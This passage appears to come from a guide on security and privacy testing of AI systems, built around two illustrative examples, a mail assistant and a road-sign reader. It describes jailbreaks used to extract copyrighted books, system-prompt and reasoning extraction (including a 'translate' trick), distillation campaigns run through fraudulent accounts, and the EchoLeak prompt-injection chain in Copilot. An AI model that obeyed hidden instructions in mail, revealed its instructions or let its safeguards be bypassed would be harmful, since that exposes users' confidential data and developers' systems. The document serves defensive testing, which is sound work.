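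Famous books can be easier to extract, perhaps because so many copies and quotations circulate online. In 2025, Cooper and others extracted pieces of copyrighted books from open-weight models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four deployed models in two phases. The researchers first asked the model to complete a short phrase from the beginning of a book. If the answer was similar enough to the original (at least 0.6 on their scale), they repeatedly asked the model to continue, to recover the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request without a jailbreak, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after one. Extraction did not always succeed.

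A refusal doesn't show that the requested text is absent from the model, so the developer should also test extraction with jailbreaks that bypass refusals, or on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The tester also needs a control for predictable text, because an assistant that completes "Please do not hesitate to" with "contact me" hasn't leaked any data.

Planted secrets solve this problem. Suppose the mail assistant's developer invents 30 six-digit door codes and adds them to the fine-tuning mail. Ten codes appear in one mail each, ten in five mails each and ten in 20 mails each. After fine-tuning, the tester ranks all 1,000,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigns them in the planted sentence, with the most probable first. Without memorisation, the median rank would be around 500,000. If the median ranks for the three groups are 410,000, 9,000 and 1 (illustrative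 figures), the model has memorised the codes that appeared 20 times, and probably also real passwords that users repeat in their mail. The developer could remove repeated passages and run the test again.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests can find leaks, but they cannot rule out a better attack next year. Differential privacy, which Dwork and others introduced in 2006, offers a guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result of the training. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible trained models:

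P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this privacy by limiting how much each record can influence a training step and then adding random noise.

The guarantee limits every membership test, including those not yet invented. The share of members a test finds is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. The table ignores δ, and its last column is illustrative.

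| ε | Most members any test can find at 0.1% false positives | Tasks the mail assistant completes |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 100% | 180 of 200 |
| 8 | 100% | 176 of 200 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 170 of 200 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 158 of 200 |

At ε = 8, the formula gives almost 300%, so it sets no limit at this false-positive rate. Some researchers consider such values of ε close to meaningless. Others point out that the added noise may still defeat practical attacks. Both can be right, but a developer who uses the second argument is again relying on tests and should not present ε = 8 as a strong guarantee.

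The main drawback is lower accuracy, often on rare cases, because the noise hides the few examples the model could learn them from. A version of the sign reader trained this way might lose more accuracy on its 100 rare signs than on its 900 common ones. Training also takes more computation. Hayes and colleagues' strong attack had limited success even against models trained the ordinary way, so these drawbacks are easier to justify for medical records or private mail than for public web pages.

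A membership test can also expose a false claim about ε. The test that found 5% of members with a false positive rate of 0.1% rules out any ε below about 3.9, before allowing for sampling error. If the developer claims ε = 1, the training code probably contains a mistake.

If the unit of protection is one mail, a user with 300 mails in the data has much less protection than ε implies, and a password that appears in 50 people's mail may still leak. The guarantee also covers only the training data, not the mail that the assistant reads while working.

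### Copying the model through its answers

Sometimes a model's answers reveal its exact parameters. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its internal state by a large matrix. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens but the state has only 1,024 numbers, the lists of 50,000 scores can vary in only 1,024 independent directions. An attacker who collects, for example, 2,000 such lists can count these directions to learn the size of the state. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a standard matrix calculation then gives a transformed version of the matrix.

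Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used a method of this kind to recover the complete final matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They estimated that recovering the same matrix from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The matrix is only one layer of each model, but the result shows why testers should examine every option of the interface, especially those that return scores as well as text.

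Attackers usually copy a model only approximately, by sending it many inputs and training another model on the answers. This method is called distillation, and companies also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a tester buys the car, shows its camera 5,000 pictures and trains a copy of the sign reader on the limits the car displays. At two pictures a minute, this takes about 42 hours. The copy agrees with the reader on 97% of new pictures, but a control model trained only on public photographs already agrees on 93%, because the control and the reader both read most signs correctly. The tester then designs altered signs on each model and tries them on the real reader. If 90 of 500 signs designed on the control fool the reader, compared with 240 of 500 designed on the copy, the copy has made the attack far more dangerous.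 This comparison of attack success is a better basis for an acceptance criterion than the comparison of agreement rates.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

Several laboratories reported large copying campaigns in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The table takes its figure for Alibaba from the September report and its figures for three other laboratories from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

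| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | June to July | Over 3.4 million |

The main target was often the model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before answering. One laboratory first sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then scaled up the techniques that worked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported similar attempts in July, in which operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating conversations, without breaking any encryption.

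The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but did not know whether a single actor was behind all the users. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. American security agencies support the laboratories' general account. The agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

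*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic later named. He is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't address the accusation of fraudulent accounts. The accusers' figures come from their own investigations and show the number of exchanges, not how much the copies improved.

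The number of requests per account is the most useful detail for testers. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. In OpenAI's case, over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in two days, an average of no more than four each. A per-account limit would hardly have affected the campaign against OpenAI. A test should spread its queries over many accounts, continue with new accounts after a ban, as Alibaba did, and measure how many answers it collects before the provider stops it.

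The tester also has to count how many ordinary customers the same controls block. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran these tests internally, using attacks that adapted to the model's responses. If 0.2% is the rate per request, 16,000 requests would recover about 32 pieces of reasoning, compared with 8,640 at the old rate.

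Hiding a model's reasoning does not prevent copying, because its answers are also useful training material. OpenAI trained one student model on exact reasoning and another on what users normally see. According to OKDiario, the model trained on exact reasoning was usually better at first, but after further training it was ahead only when it could use the most computation.

### System instructions and other users' mail

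The mail assistant also holds information that wasn't in its training data. Its system instructions, the standing text from its developer, may describe its rules and tools. To test whether they leak, the tester adds a unique marker to them and tries several kinds of request to get the assistant to reveal them. The tester should also look for translations and summaries, which may not contain the marker. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attacker got Claude to reveal its reasoning by having it "translate" the text. A model may also invent plausible instructions that look like a leak, so the tester has to compare each answer with the real text.

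The severity of a leak depends on what the instructions contain. A password in them is a design fault, and the developer should remove it whatever the test shows. A list of rules for spotting suspicious mail is less sensitive, but it could help an attacker write mail that gets past them. If the attack success rate rises when testers receive the full instructions, the defence depends partly on secrecy. The higher rate is then the one to report, because the claim about the assistant is already meant to hold against an attacker who knows its defences.

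Leaks between users need a stricter criterion. The tester creates two accounts, puts an invented customer number in the first mailbox and tries to obtain it from the second account. The system fails if this works even once. The number could travel through a shared search index, stored answers, the assistant's memory or later fine-tuning, so the tester should try each of these routes, including while many users are active. Repeating one request 3,000 times without a leak is much weaker evidence, because the fault may appear only when two users ask similar questions within seconds of each other. The injection tests cover leaks caused by hostile mail.

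OpenAI found a less obvious way for one user's data to reach another. Its service gives the customer's software an encrypted block of the model's reasoning to send back with the next request. Tom's Hardware reports that someone who already had another user's block could replay it and recover the contents until OpenAI fixed the flaw. Independent researchers also passed blocks from leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models, which wrote them out in plain text. These attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them to the companies. A tester should therefore try to reuse every stored item under a different account and with every model the service offers.

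Testing the assistant will not reveal what a supplier does with the mail. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude, many of them from services that route requests to different models. These conversations contained the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people. A developer who rents a model through such a service needs contracts and records that show where each request goes.

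## Testing the surrounding software, overload and recovery

An intruder who has the password to the mail server can read every message without fooling the mail assistant's model. A system can be weak even if its model is strong, because many other components can fail. The serving software runs the model and passes requests to it. Other code loads the model file, and some file formats allow commands to run during loading. Plug-ins connect the assistant to calendars and web pages, and they need credentials such as passwords and access tokens. Logs may contain copies of private mail. An update can replace any of these components overnight.

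For this reason, *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI* (2023) recommends that organisations keep their ordinary security work and add AI-specific practices to it. Polemi and Praça wrote the framework for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### A penetration test in order

In a penetration test, people try to break into a system as an attacker would, with its owner's permission. For the mail assistant, they could work in this order:

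1. List every server, model file, plug-in, credential, log and update channel, with its version and owner.
2. Compare the versions with public lists of known flaws, and check whether an attacker could reach each flaw in this installation.
3. Try every credential on things it should not open. A token for reading the calendar should not be able to send mail.
4. Send forbidden requests directly to the connected tools, without going through the model.
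5. Try to combine minor weaknesses into a serious attack.

The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, provides a useful four-layer checklist for the inventory: application, model, infrastructure and data.

For the fourth step, the tester can reuse the simple program that requested every forbidden action in the earlier test of the assistant's limits. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends the same direct approach for search indexes, in which the tester queries the index with one user's credentials and looks for another user's documents. If any appear, the index has failed, even if the model would not have used them.

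Attacks on ordinary software often work every time or not at all, but an attack through a language model might work in 3 of 50 runs, so the tester has to report a rate. Repairs are also harder to confirm. A developer can correct a faulty line of code and rerun the attack, but a retrained model may still be vulnerable to a variant. An agent also already holds credentials, so an attacker who can influence it may not need to steal any. Testers should therefore check that the agent cannot suppress or alter the logs of its own actions.

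If the developer rents the model, the provider's servers are usually outside the test. The report should list them as untested.

### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) combined several weaknesses. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes four steps. A stranger's email with hidden instructions got past a filter for hostile text. Copilot's answer then included a web address containing confidential data, in a format that the link filter missed. The user's program tried to load an image from that address without the user clicking anything. A block on unknown websites should have stopped the request, but a Microsoft service on the permitted list forwarded it.

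The security company Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Because reputable scores can differ this much, a tester should also state what an attacker could obtain.

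A tester who tried only an unknown website would have concluded that the block worked. A better test is to plant a unique marker in a confidential file, send hostile emails and look for the marker in all outgoing requests, including those that pass through permitted services. The tester also needs to control the server that would receive the data. In a related case, Shadowleak, the request came from the servers running ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, so the victim's own monitoring might not have recorded it.

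### Flaws in the software that serves models

Oligo Security found critical flaws in serving software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The programs loaded incoming data unsafely, which could let an attacker run commands on the server. The flaw spread because developers had copied code between projects, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News (2025) traces the flaw to Meta's Llama framework (CVE-2024-50050).

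A scan for known flaws could have found the original flaw once it was catalogued, but not copies that nobody had reported. Searching the code for the unsafe loading method would have found both. The tester should then check which of these connections an outsider can reach.

Other flaws appear only when several people use the server at once. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each with fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs, in this case groups of overlapping requests. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the developers confirmed ten. Of the 13 that the paper sorts by type, seven were failures to keep requests apart, four slowed down other users and two caused crashes or hangs.

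In one example, a user's answer contained a wrong value from somebody else's request. In another, a valid request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first token, then stopped their requests. The server reported no error in either case, and a test that sends one request at a time would miss both. The mail assistant's tester can send each request alone, then again among many others, and compare the answers and waiting times. Because answers can differ by chance, Zhao and colleagues replayed suspicious cases under controlled conditions before counting them.

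### A compromised AI package

LiteLLM is a Python package that connects software to language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions containing malware that collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the probable origin as Trivy, a security scanner the project used when preparing releases, through which the attackers had apparently stolen publishing credentials.

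PyPI, the public index that distributed the package, received the first warning after 1 hour 19 minutes and quarantined the package after 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM says the versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure seems safer for planning, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. Trend Micro reports that people noticed the attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines, so the discovery was partly luck.

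Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. They normally install the package about 1,700 times a minute, so PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations automatically took the latest version. Developers who had set a specific version in advance avoided the malware. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each component's version and checksum, and a waiting period, such as three days, before installing anything new. The waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so developers need a way to make exceptions.

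To test these precautions, the mail assistant's developer could put a harmless new version of a component in a private package index and start the usual build. If the build installs it without approval, a malicious version could have entered the same way. The harmless version can also try to read a decoy cloud key and send it to the tester. This shows whether the build environment exposes its credentials and whether anyone receives an alarm.

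### Ordinary overload and expensive inputs

A system also fails if legitimate users cannot get an answer. In a load test, the tester raises the number of requests in steps past the expected peak and records response times and errors. *Statement 28* of the Australian government's guidance requires government agencies to test response times and resource use under various loads.

An attacker can cause an overload with few requests if each one takes a lot of computation. *ThinkTrap* (2025) explains that a language model makes a full pass through its network for every token it writes, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer. A short email that triggers a very long answer can therefore get past limits on the number and size of incoming messages.

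Suppose the mail assistant's provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (illustrative prices). An ordinary request with 3,000 tokens of input and 400 of output costs 1 cent. A hostile email of the same length that triggers 20,000 tokens of output costs the developer 20.6 cents, about 21 times as much, while the sender pays almost nothing. Limiting output to 2,000 tokens would reduce this to 2.6 cents, so a thousand such emails would cost the developer $26 instead of $206.

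Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, collect published results for many kinds of system.

| Target | What increased | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Translation models, after a change to one character or token | Computing time on an ordinary processor | 1.85 to 32.5 |
| Open-source language models | Length of the answer | About 2 to 13 |
| Reasoning models that read planted problems | Reasoning work | Up to 46 |
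| Shared language-model servers | Wait for the first token | Up to 20 to 280 |
| Agents with altered tool descriptions | Cost per request | Up to 658 |
| Camera systems that track objects | Time spent on tracking | 453.8 on average |

These factors can't be ranked against each other, because each study measured something different and used its own baseline. Some depend mainly on the developer's settings. One study found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than they normally need. If an attack always reaches the limit, halving the limit roughly halves the factor.

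*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) proposes two measures, an over-generation factor and a stall rate, for comparing how easily an attacker can prolong different models' answers. A tester should still record time and cost, because a long answer from a small model may be cheaper than a short one from a large model.

### When a slow component makes the system late

If a component normally takes a share f of the total processing time and an attack makes that component A times slower, the whole system takes this many times as long, provided its components run one after another:

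1 + f × (A − 1)

In the camera study in the table, tracking took 453.8 times as long as normal, but the whole camera system took only 28.4 times as long. By this formula, tracking normally accounts for about 6% of the total time.

Suppose the sign reader needs 40 ms per image, has a deadline of 100 ms and spends 10% of its time sorting possible signs. If an attack makes the sorting ten times slower, the total rises to 76 ms, which is still fast enough. If the sorting is 20 times slower, the total is 116 ms and the result comes too late. The total reaches the deadline when the sorting is 16 times slower.

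Gu and colleagues also describe an independent check of four published attacks on object detectors. The attacks did not work on other versions or sizes of the detector, and each of three defences removed their effect on the number of detected objects. The sign reader's developer should therefore measure the delay in the real car before spending money on a defence. The consequences of any delay depend on how the car responds to late results. In simulated driving, the tracking attack led to crashes in about 95% of cases, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

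For a shared service, the tester should measure what happens to ordinary users. The table shows an illustrative load test of the mail assistant.

| Load | Median response time | Slowest 1% take at least | Ordinary requests answered within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary requests a minute | 3 s | 9 s | 99.8% |
| 300 ordinary requests a minute | 5 s | 24 s | 99.1% |
| 100 ordinary and 5 expensive requests a minute | 4 s | 95 s | 91.0% |

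Five resource-intensive requests a minute do more damage than 200 additional ordinary ones, although the median hardly shows it. The tester should also measure how long the backlog lasts after the heavy requests stop.

The usual defence is to limit the work a system does, but it matters which stage is limited. Limiting the number of objects a detector reports does not reduce the work of sorting thousands of candidates beforehand. When researchers instead limited the number of objects entering each matching step of a tracker, tracking time under attack fell from 139.9 to 12.6 ms.

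Limits can also block legitimate work. In one test of a shared service, an overall cap reduced the response time of the slowest 1% of ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms, but the service also rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who had not logged in, up from 2.8%. The mail assistant's tester should include very long, genuine threads, which a tight limit might cut off.

### Causing failures on purpose

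Fault injection means deliberately causing a component to fail and observing how the rest of the system reacts. *Statement 28* requires Australian agencies to use fault injection but only recommends red teaming.

The mail assistant's tester could disconnect the model provider, make the calendar return errors, let a password expire or fill the log server's disk. A less obvious fault occurs when the mail server sends a reply but its confirmation never reaches the assistant, which may then send the reply again. If the assistant sends duplicate replies in 6 of 50 test runs, the developer needs to add a check for them, even though both the model and the mail server work correctly. OWASP also suggests testing what an agent does when its context window, the text it can process at once, is full, or when it has completed only part of a task.

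For each fault, the developer has to define a safe state. For the mail assistant, this could mean saving drafts but sending nothing. For the sign reader, it could mean blanking the display within half a second. If the car also controls its own speed, the driver has to take over, so the test must include drivers. The tester can blank the display without warning in a simulator and measure how long volunteers take to notice and adjust their speed. This can reveal an alarm that only the engineers recognise, which a software test would miss.

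An attacker may also trigger the safe state on purpose. If one strange email restricts the mail assistant to drafts across the whole company, the attacker can disrupt the service without overloading it. The tester should therefore count how many users a single outsider can affect.

### A recovery test for the mail assistant

Suppose a thief has copied the access token that the mail assistant uses to send messages. The developer requires an alarm to be raised within 15 minutes, the thief's access to be cut off within 45 minutes and full service to be restored within four hours. To test these limits, the tester uses a copied token in a practice environment to send one harmless message a minute. The on-call staff know that tests take place but not when. All figures are illustrative.

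| Minutes after the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tester sends the first message with the copied token |
| 14 | Monitoring raises an alarm |
| 31 | A staff member switches the assistant to drafts only |
| 39 | The staff member revokes the token |
| 54 | The mail server rejects the tester's message for the first time |
| 200 | The assistant returns to service with a new token |

The alarm and the restoration meet their targets, but the thief keeps access for nine minutes too long. Switching to drafts does not stop the thief, who uses the token directly rather than through the assistant. Revoking the token does not end access immediately, because the mail server accepts existing sessions for another 15 minutes. The tester sends 54 messages, 15 of them after the revocation. If the tester had stopped when the administration page showed "revoked", the test would have passed.

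Shortening sessions to five minutes would end access after 44 minutes, just within the target. But one test on a weekday afternoon is weak evidence for such a narrow margin. If the alarm came at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and nobody read it for 95 minutes, the thief would have access for more than two hours. The developer could have the system revoke the token automatically after an alarm, but a false alarm would then interrupt everybody's mail. Automation can also be slow. PyPI automatically quarantined another compromised package, telnyx, only after 3 hours 42 minutes because the process depended on people's reports.

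Before restoring the service, the developer has to remove what the attacker left behind. The tester can plant a marked hostile email, delete it from the mailbox and check whether the assistant's search index or memory still contains it. The developer then measures the baseline again. LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, compared earlier releases with the source code and published a clean version six days after it was attacked.

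When an attack succeeds but sets off an alarm, OWASP allows testers to take the response to the alarm into account. This makes sense only if the response comes before the damage is done. Staff can stop a thief who sends one message a minute, but the LiteLLM malware collected credentials when somebody installed the package. Revoking the credentials afterwards could only prevent further use.

### Do combined attacks need their own exercise?

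Separate tests by a security team and a model team have clear advantages. Each team knows its methods, and a failure is easier to trace to one component. An attack that needs several weaknesses also fails if any one of them is missing. The automatic version of EchoLeak, for example, would not have worked without the Microsoft service that forwarded requests.

Each weakness can look too minor to repair on its own. Suppose the model team finds that hidden text makes the mail assistant copy confidential information into a draft in 2% of runs. This seems tolerable because the assistant doesn't send the draft. The security team finds that a plug-in copies drafts to a folder shared with a supplier, which also seems tolerable because drafts rarely contain secrets. Together, the two weaknesses let the supplier obtain confidential mail by sending the assistant a message with hidden text.

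Some measurements also support testing the whole system. A survey by Gu and colleagues describes a study of systems made of several models, in which an attack on the most vulnerable single model increased computation 117-fold. An attack that took account of how the models pass work to each other increased it 2,407-fold. The survey found no defence that had been shown to limit such an attack across a whole system.

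A combined exercise therefore seems worthwhile for any system that can do serious harm, but only after the separate tests. Otherwise, expensive specialists will spend their time on flaws that an ordinary scan would find. Testing every combination of weaknesses is rarely practical, since 20 minor ones form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is better to choose a harmful outcome, such as getting a marked file out of a practice mailbox, and let a mixed team try to achieve it by any permitted route.

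If the team succeeds, it can repeat the attack with each weakness repaired in turn to learn which repairs stop the attack and whether it can find a way around them. Repairing only the weakness that is easiest to fix may stop that attack, but later attacks can still use the others.

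## Deciding whether the system passes, and when to test again

The sign reader got 930 of 1,000 signs right in heavy rain, and its claim requires 92%. But the claim also requires 95% confidence, and another 1,000 signs could easily have given a result a point lower. The tester therefore calculates a one-sided lower bound, using a method that puts the bound above the true accuracy in only about 5% of tests. If the reader gets a share p of n images right, the usual approximation is:

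lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the sign reader, this is 93.0% minus 1.3 points, or 91.7%, so the test has not established the claim. (All figures for the two example systems are again illustrative.)

The test has not refuted the claim either. With a plus sign instead of the minus, the formula gives an upper bound of 94.3%, so the true accuracy could be above or below 92%. An undecided claim should not count as a pass, but the developer should collect more data before spending money on repairs. If the upper bound were below 92%, the reader itself would need work.

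### How many images are enough

At the same observed rate of 93%, about 1,760 images would raise the lower bound to 92%. An exact calculation requires about 2,000. Neither number is a safe plan, because a reader whose true accuracy is 93% will score below 93%, and so fail, in about half of all tests. For an 80% chance of passing, the team needs about 4,000 images. A reader with a true accuracy of 95% would need only a few hundred, so improving the system can take less work than proving that a marginal one is good enough.

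The team cannot keep adding images and recalculating until the bound reaches 92%, because each recalculation gives the system another chance to pass by luck. To check twice, the team can plan both checks in advance and allow a 2.5% chance of error in each.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Suppose the 1,000 images come from 20 drives with 50 signs each, and errors tend to occur together because a whole drive shares the same rain and the same dirty windscreen. If the correlation between two images from one drive is 0.05, the effective number of images is:

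1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 290

The lower bound then falls to 90.5%. More drives would help more than more signs per drive.

The developer might prefer to narrow the claim, since the reader did badly only above 35 mm of rain an hour. Below that, it got 852 of 900 signs right, which gives a lower bound of 93.4%. But the team chose the new limit from these results, so it needs new images to test the narrower claim. The product also has to recognise when rain exceeds 35 mm an hour and blank the display.

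### No success in 300 hostile mails

The mail assistant is claimed to let at most 1 in 100 hostile mails succeed. Suppose its developer has repaired the weaknesses found earlier, and testers send 300 new mails without a single success. If each mail succeeds independently with probability r, the probability of no successes is (1 − r)^300. This equals 5% when r is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on r is just under 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n attempts without a success is about 3/n.

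The table shows how many attempts a test needs if the team decides in advance to tolerate a few successes.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed for a limit of 1% | Attempts needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |

The shortest test often fails good systems. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing, because it must get through 299 attempts without a success. Allowing two successes in 628 attempts raises its chance of passing to 39%.

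A bigger problem with the bound of 1% is that testers can't draw a random sample of the mails that future attackers will write, as they can with images of the rain the sign reader will operate in. The 300 mails came from particular testers with particular tools and ideas, so the bound applies only to more mails written by the same people in the same way.

Real attackers choose which attacks to use. Suppose the assistant mishandles a rare type of attachment that only one in 500 of the testers' mails would use. There is a 55% chance that none of the 300 mails will reveal this flaw, but an attacker who has read about it will use that attachment in every mail. Attackers also learn from failures and share what works, so their success rate can rise even if the assistant stays the same.

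Here too, it is doubtful that the attempts are independent. If the 300 mails are ten variants each of 30 ideas, and the variants of each idea always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 30 attempts and the upper bound is 9.5%.

### What can stand in for a probability

Since no sample represents future attackers, the tester should also report how hard the team tried, starting with the working hours, queries and computing time it used and the kinds of attack it attempted. The kinds of attack matter because 300 hours spent on one technique is different evidence from 300 hours spread across ten.

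The testers' skill matters as much. Past successes against similar systems are one indication of skill. The developer can also plant eight weaknesses in a practice copy of the assistant without telling the testers where they are. If the testers find seven, their failure to break the real version is some evidence that it is secure, but it is very little evidence if they find only two. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so even a good score does not show that the team would find everything.

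The most useful figure is often the attacker's budget at which the system fails. The claim being tested for the mail assistant covers attackers with up to 500 practice drafts per mail, but the testers can go past 500 to find where it fails.

| Practice drafts per mail | Scenarios broken, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 500 (the claim's limit) | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 6 |

The assistant withstands attacks within the claim's budget in these scenarios, but an attacker with four times as many drafts succeeds in one. That margin is small when AI models can write the drafts. A developer who sees this table may limit the assistant's permissions before release, even though the test has not contradicted the claim.

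### The argument for statistically valid tests

Some certifiers want every assessment to centre on random sampling. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, compare it to the randomised studies that measure whether a medicine works. They argue that training a large network is so unpredictable that a model may handle three or four inputs properly and fail on another one between them, so its quality can only be measured as the share of random cases it handles properly. They ask for three things: a description of the application precise enough to draw random samples from it, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a test on independent samples.

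They criticised the draft AI Act of the time for demanding extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. They also reject fixed test sets for certification, because information about a fixed set eventually leaks into training. In their view, calling test data "sufficiently representative" is meaningless unless the data are a random sample drawn after training ended.

Doms worked for TÜV Austria, which sells certification and so has an interest in mandatory testing, but the statistical argument is standard. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit catalogue that TÜV Austria has been developing on these lines since 2019. One of its examples shows how much sample size matters. A classifier must be more than 90% accurate, and it gets 94% of the test cases right. With 94 of 100 correct, it fails, because a classifier with a true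 accuracy of only 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. With 188 of 200 correct, it passes, because that chance falls to 3.2%.

The catalogue also requires the developer to state how it drew the test cases, because their mix affects the score, just as the mix of moderate and very heavy rain affects the sign reader's score. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a factory where 80% of the metal parts are blue and the rest are red. In a simple random sample, an inspection system can reach 80% accuracy while misjudging every red part. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, the system must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to reach 80%.

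Auditors using the catalogue have repeatedly found developers who simulated difficult conditions with image filters instead of recording them, or who put images from one video into both the training and the test data. The second mistake is a form of data leakage, in which the model gets information during training that it should not have. Schweighofer and colleagues mention an early model for detecting pneumonia, whose developers split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at random between training and test data. Some patients had X-rays in both sets, so the model could recognise patients as well as disease. Its performance fell once the developers kept each patient's X-rays in the same set. The sign reader's team should likewise keep all photographs of one physical sign in the same set.

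This approach covers attacks less completely. Nessler and colleagues call protection against attackers important but place it second to statistical quality. Under the catalogue, the developer should identify possible attacks, assess possible defences and run current attack methods against the model, but in 2025 it still left poisoning and privacy attacks to future work. This order of priority seems reasonable for the sign reader, which encounters rain far more often than vandalism, but it suits the mail assistant less well because any stranger can write to it.

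### Several claims and several versions

A test with 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a system that should fail, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of tests. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend controlling this overall chance. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted overall chance by the number of tests. To keep it at 5% across five claims, a developer would allow each test a 1% chance of error, which means testing each claim with 99% confidence.

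The correction is unnecessary if the sign reader must meet all five claims to be released. A version that misses one claim can then pass only if the test of that claim passes it by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5% even without the correction. It is needed when customers will rely on the claims separately.

It matters most when a developer keeps submitting new versions. If 20 versions are all slightly too weak, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this for systems that somebody regularly retrains:

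- In fixed sequence testing, the developer tests the versions in order, each at the full 5%. The first failure ends the sequence, and no later version can pass under that plan.
- In the fallback procedure, each version gets a share of the 5% in advance, for example 1.25% for each of four versions. A failure then does not end the sequence, but each test is stricter.

The first method penalizes a developer whose good version has one unlucky test, while the second needs more data for each version. Both need new test images, since a team that knows which signs the last version misread will probably fix those specific errors.

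### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing attack success rates often doesn't support the conclusions people draw about systems or attack methods. This matters to buyers, who often want to know which of two systems is safer. Using ideas from social-science measurement and statistics, the researchers trace many of these unsupported conclusions to comparing unlike things or using measurements that don't capture what they are meant to capture.

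Attack success rates are not directly comparable when attackers had different numbers of attempts. Suppose attackers succeed against model A in 2% of scenarios with one attempt each, and against model B in 10% with 15 attempts each. After 15 attempts, model A's rate could be anywhere from about 2%, if it is very weak in a few scenarios, to about 26%, if it is slightly weak in all of them. The two published figures therefore don't show which model is safer.

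Test results also depend on how much effort testers put into their attacks. In the US government's tests, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, so a model tested only with old attacks will look better than one for which testers developed new ones.

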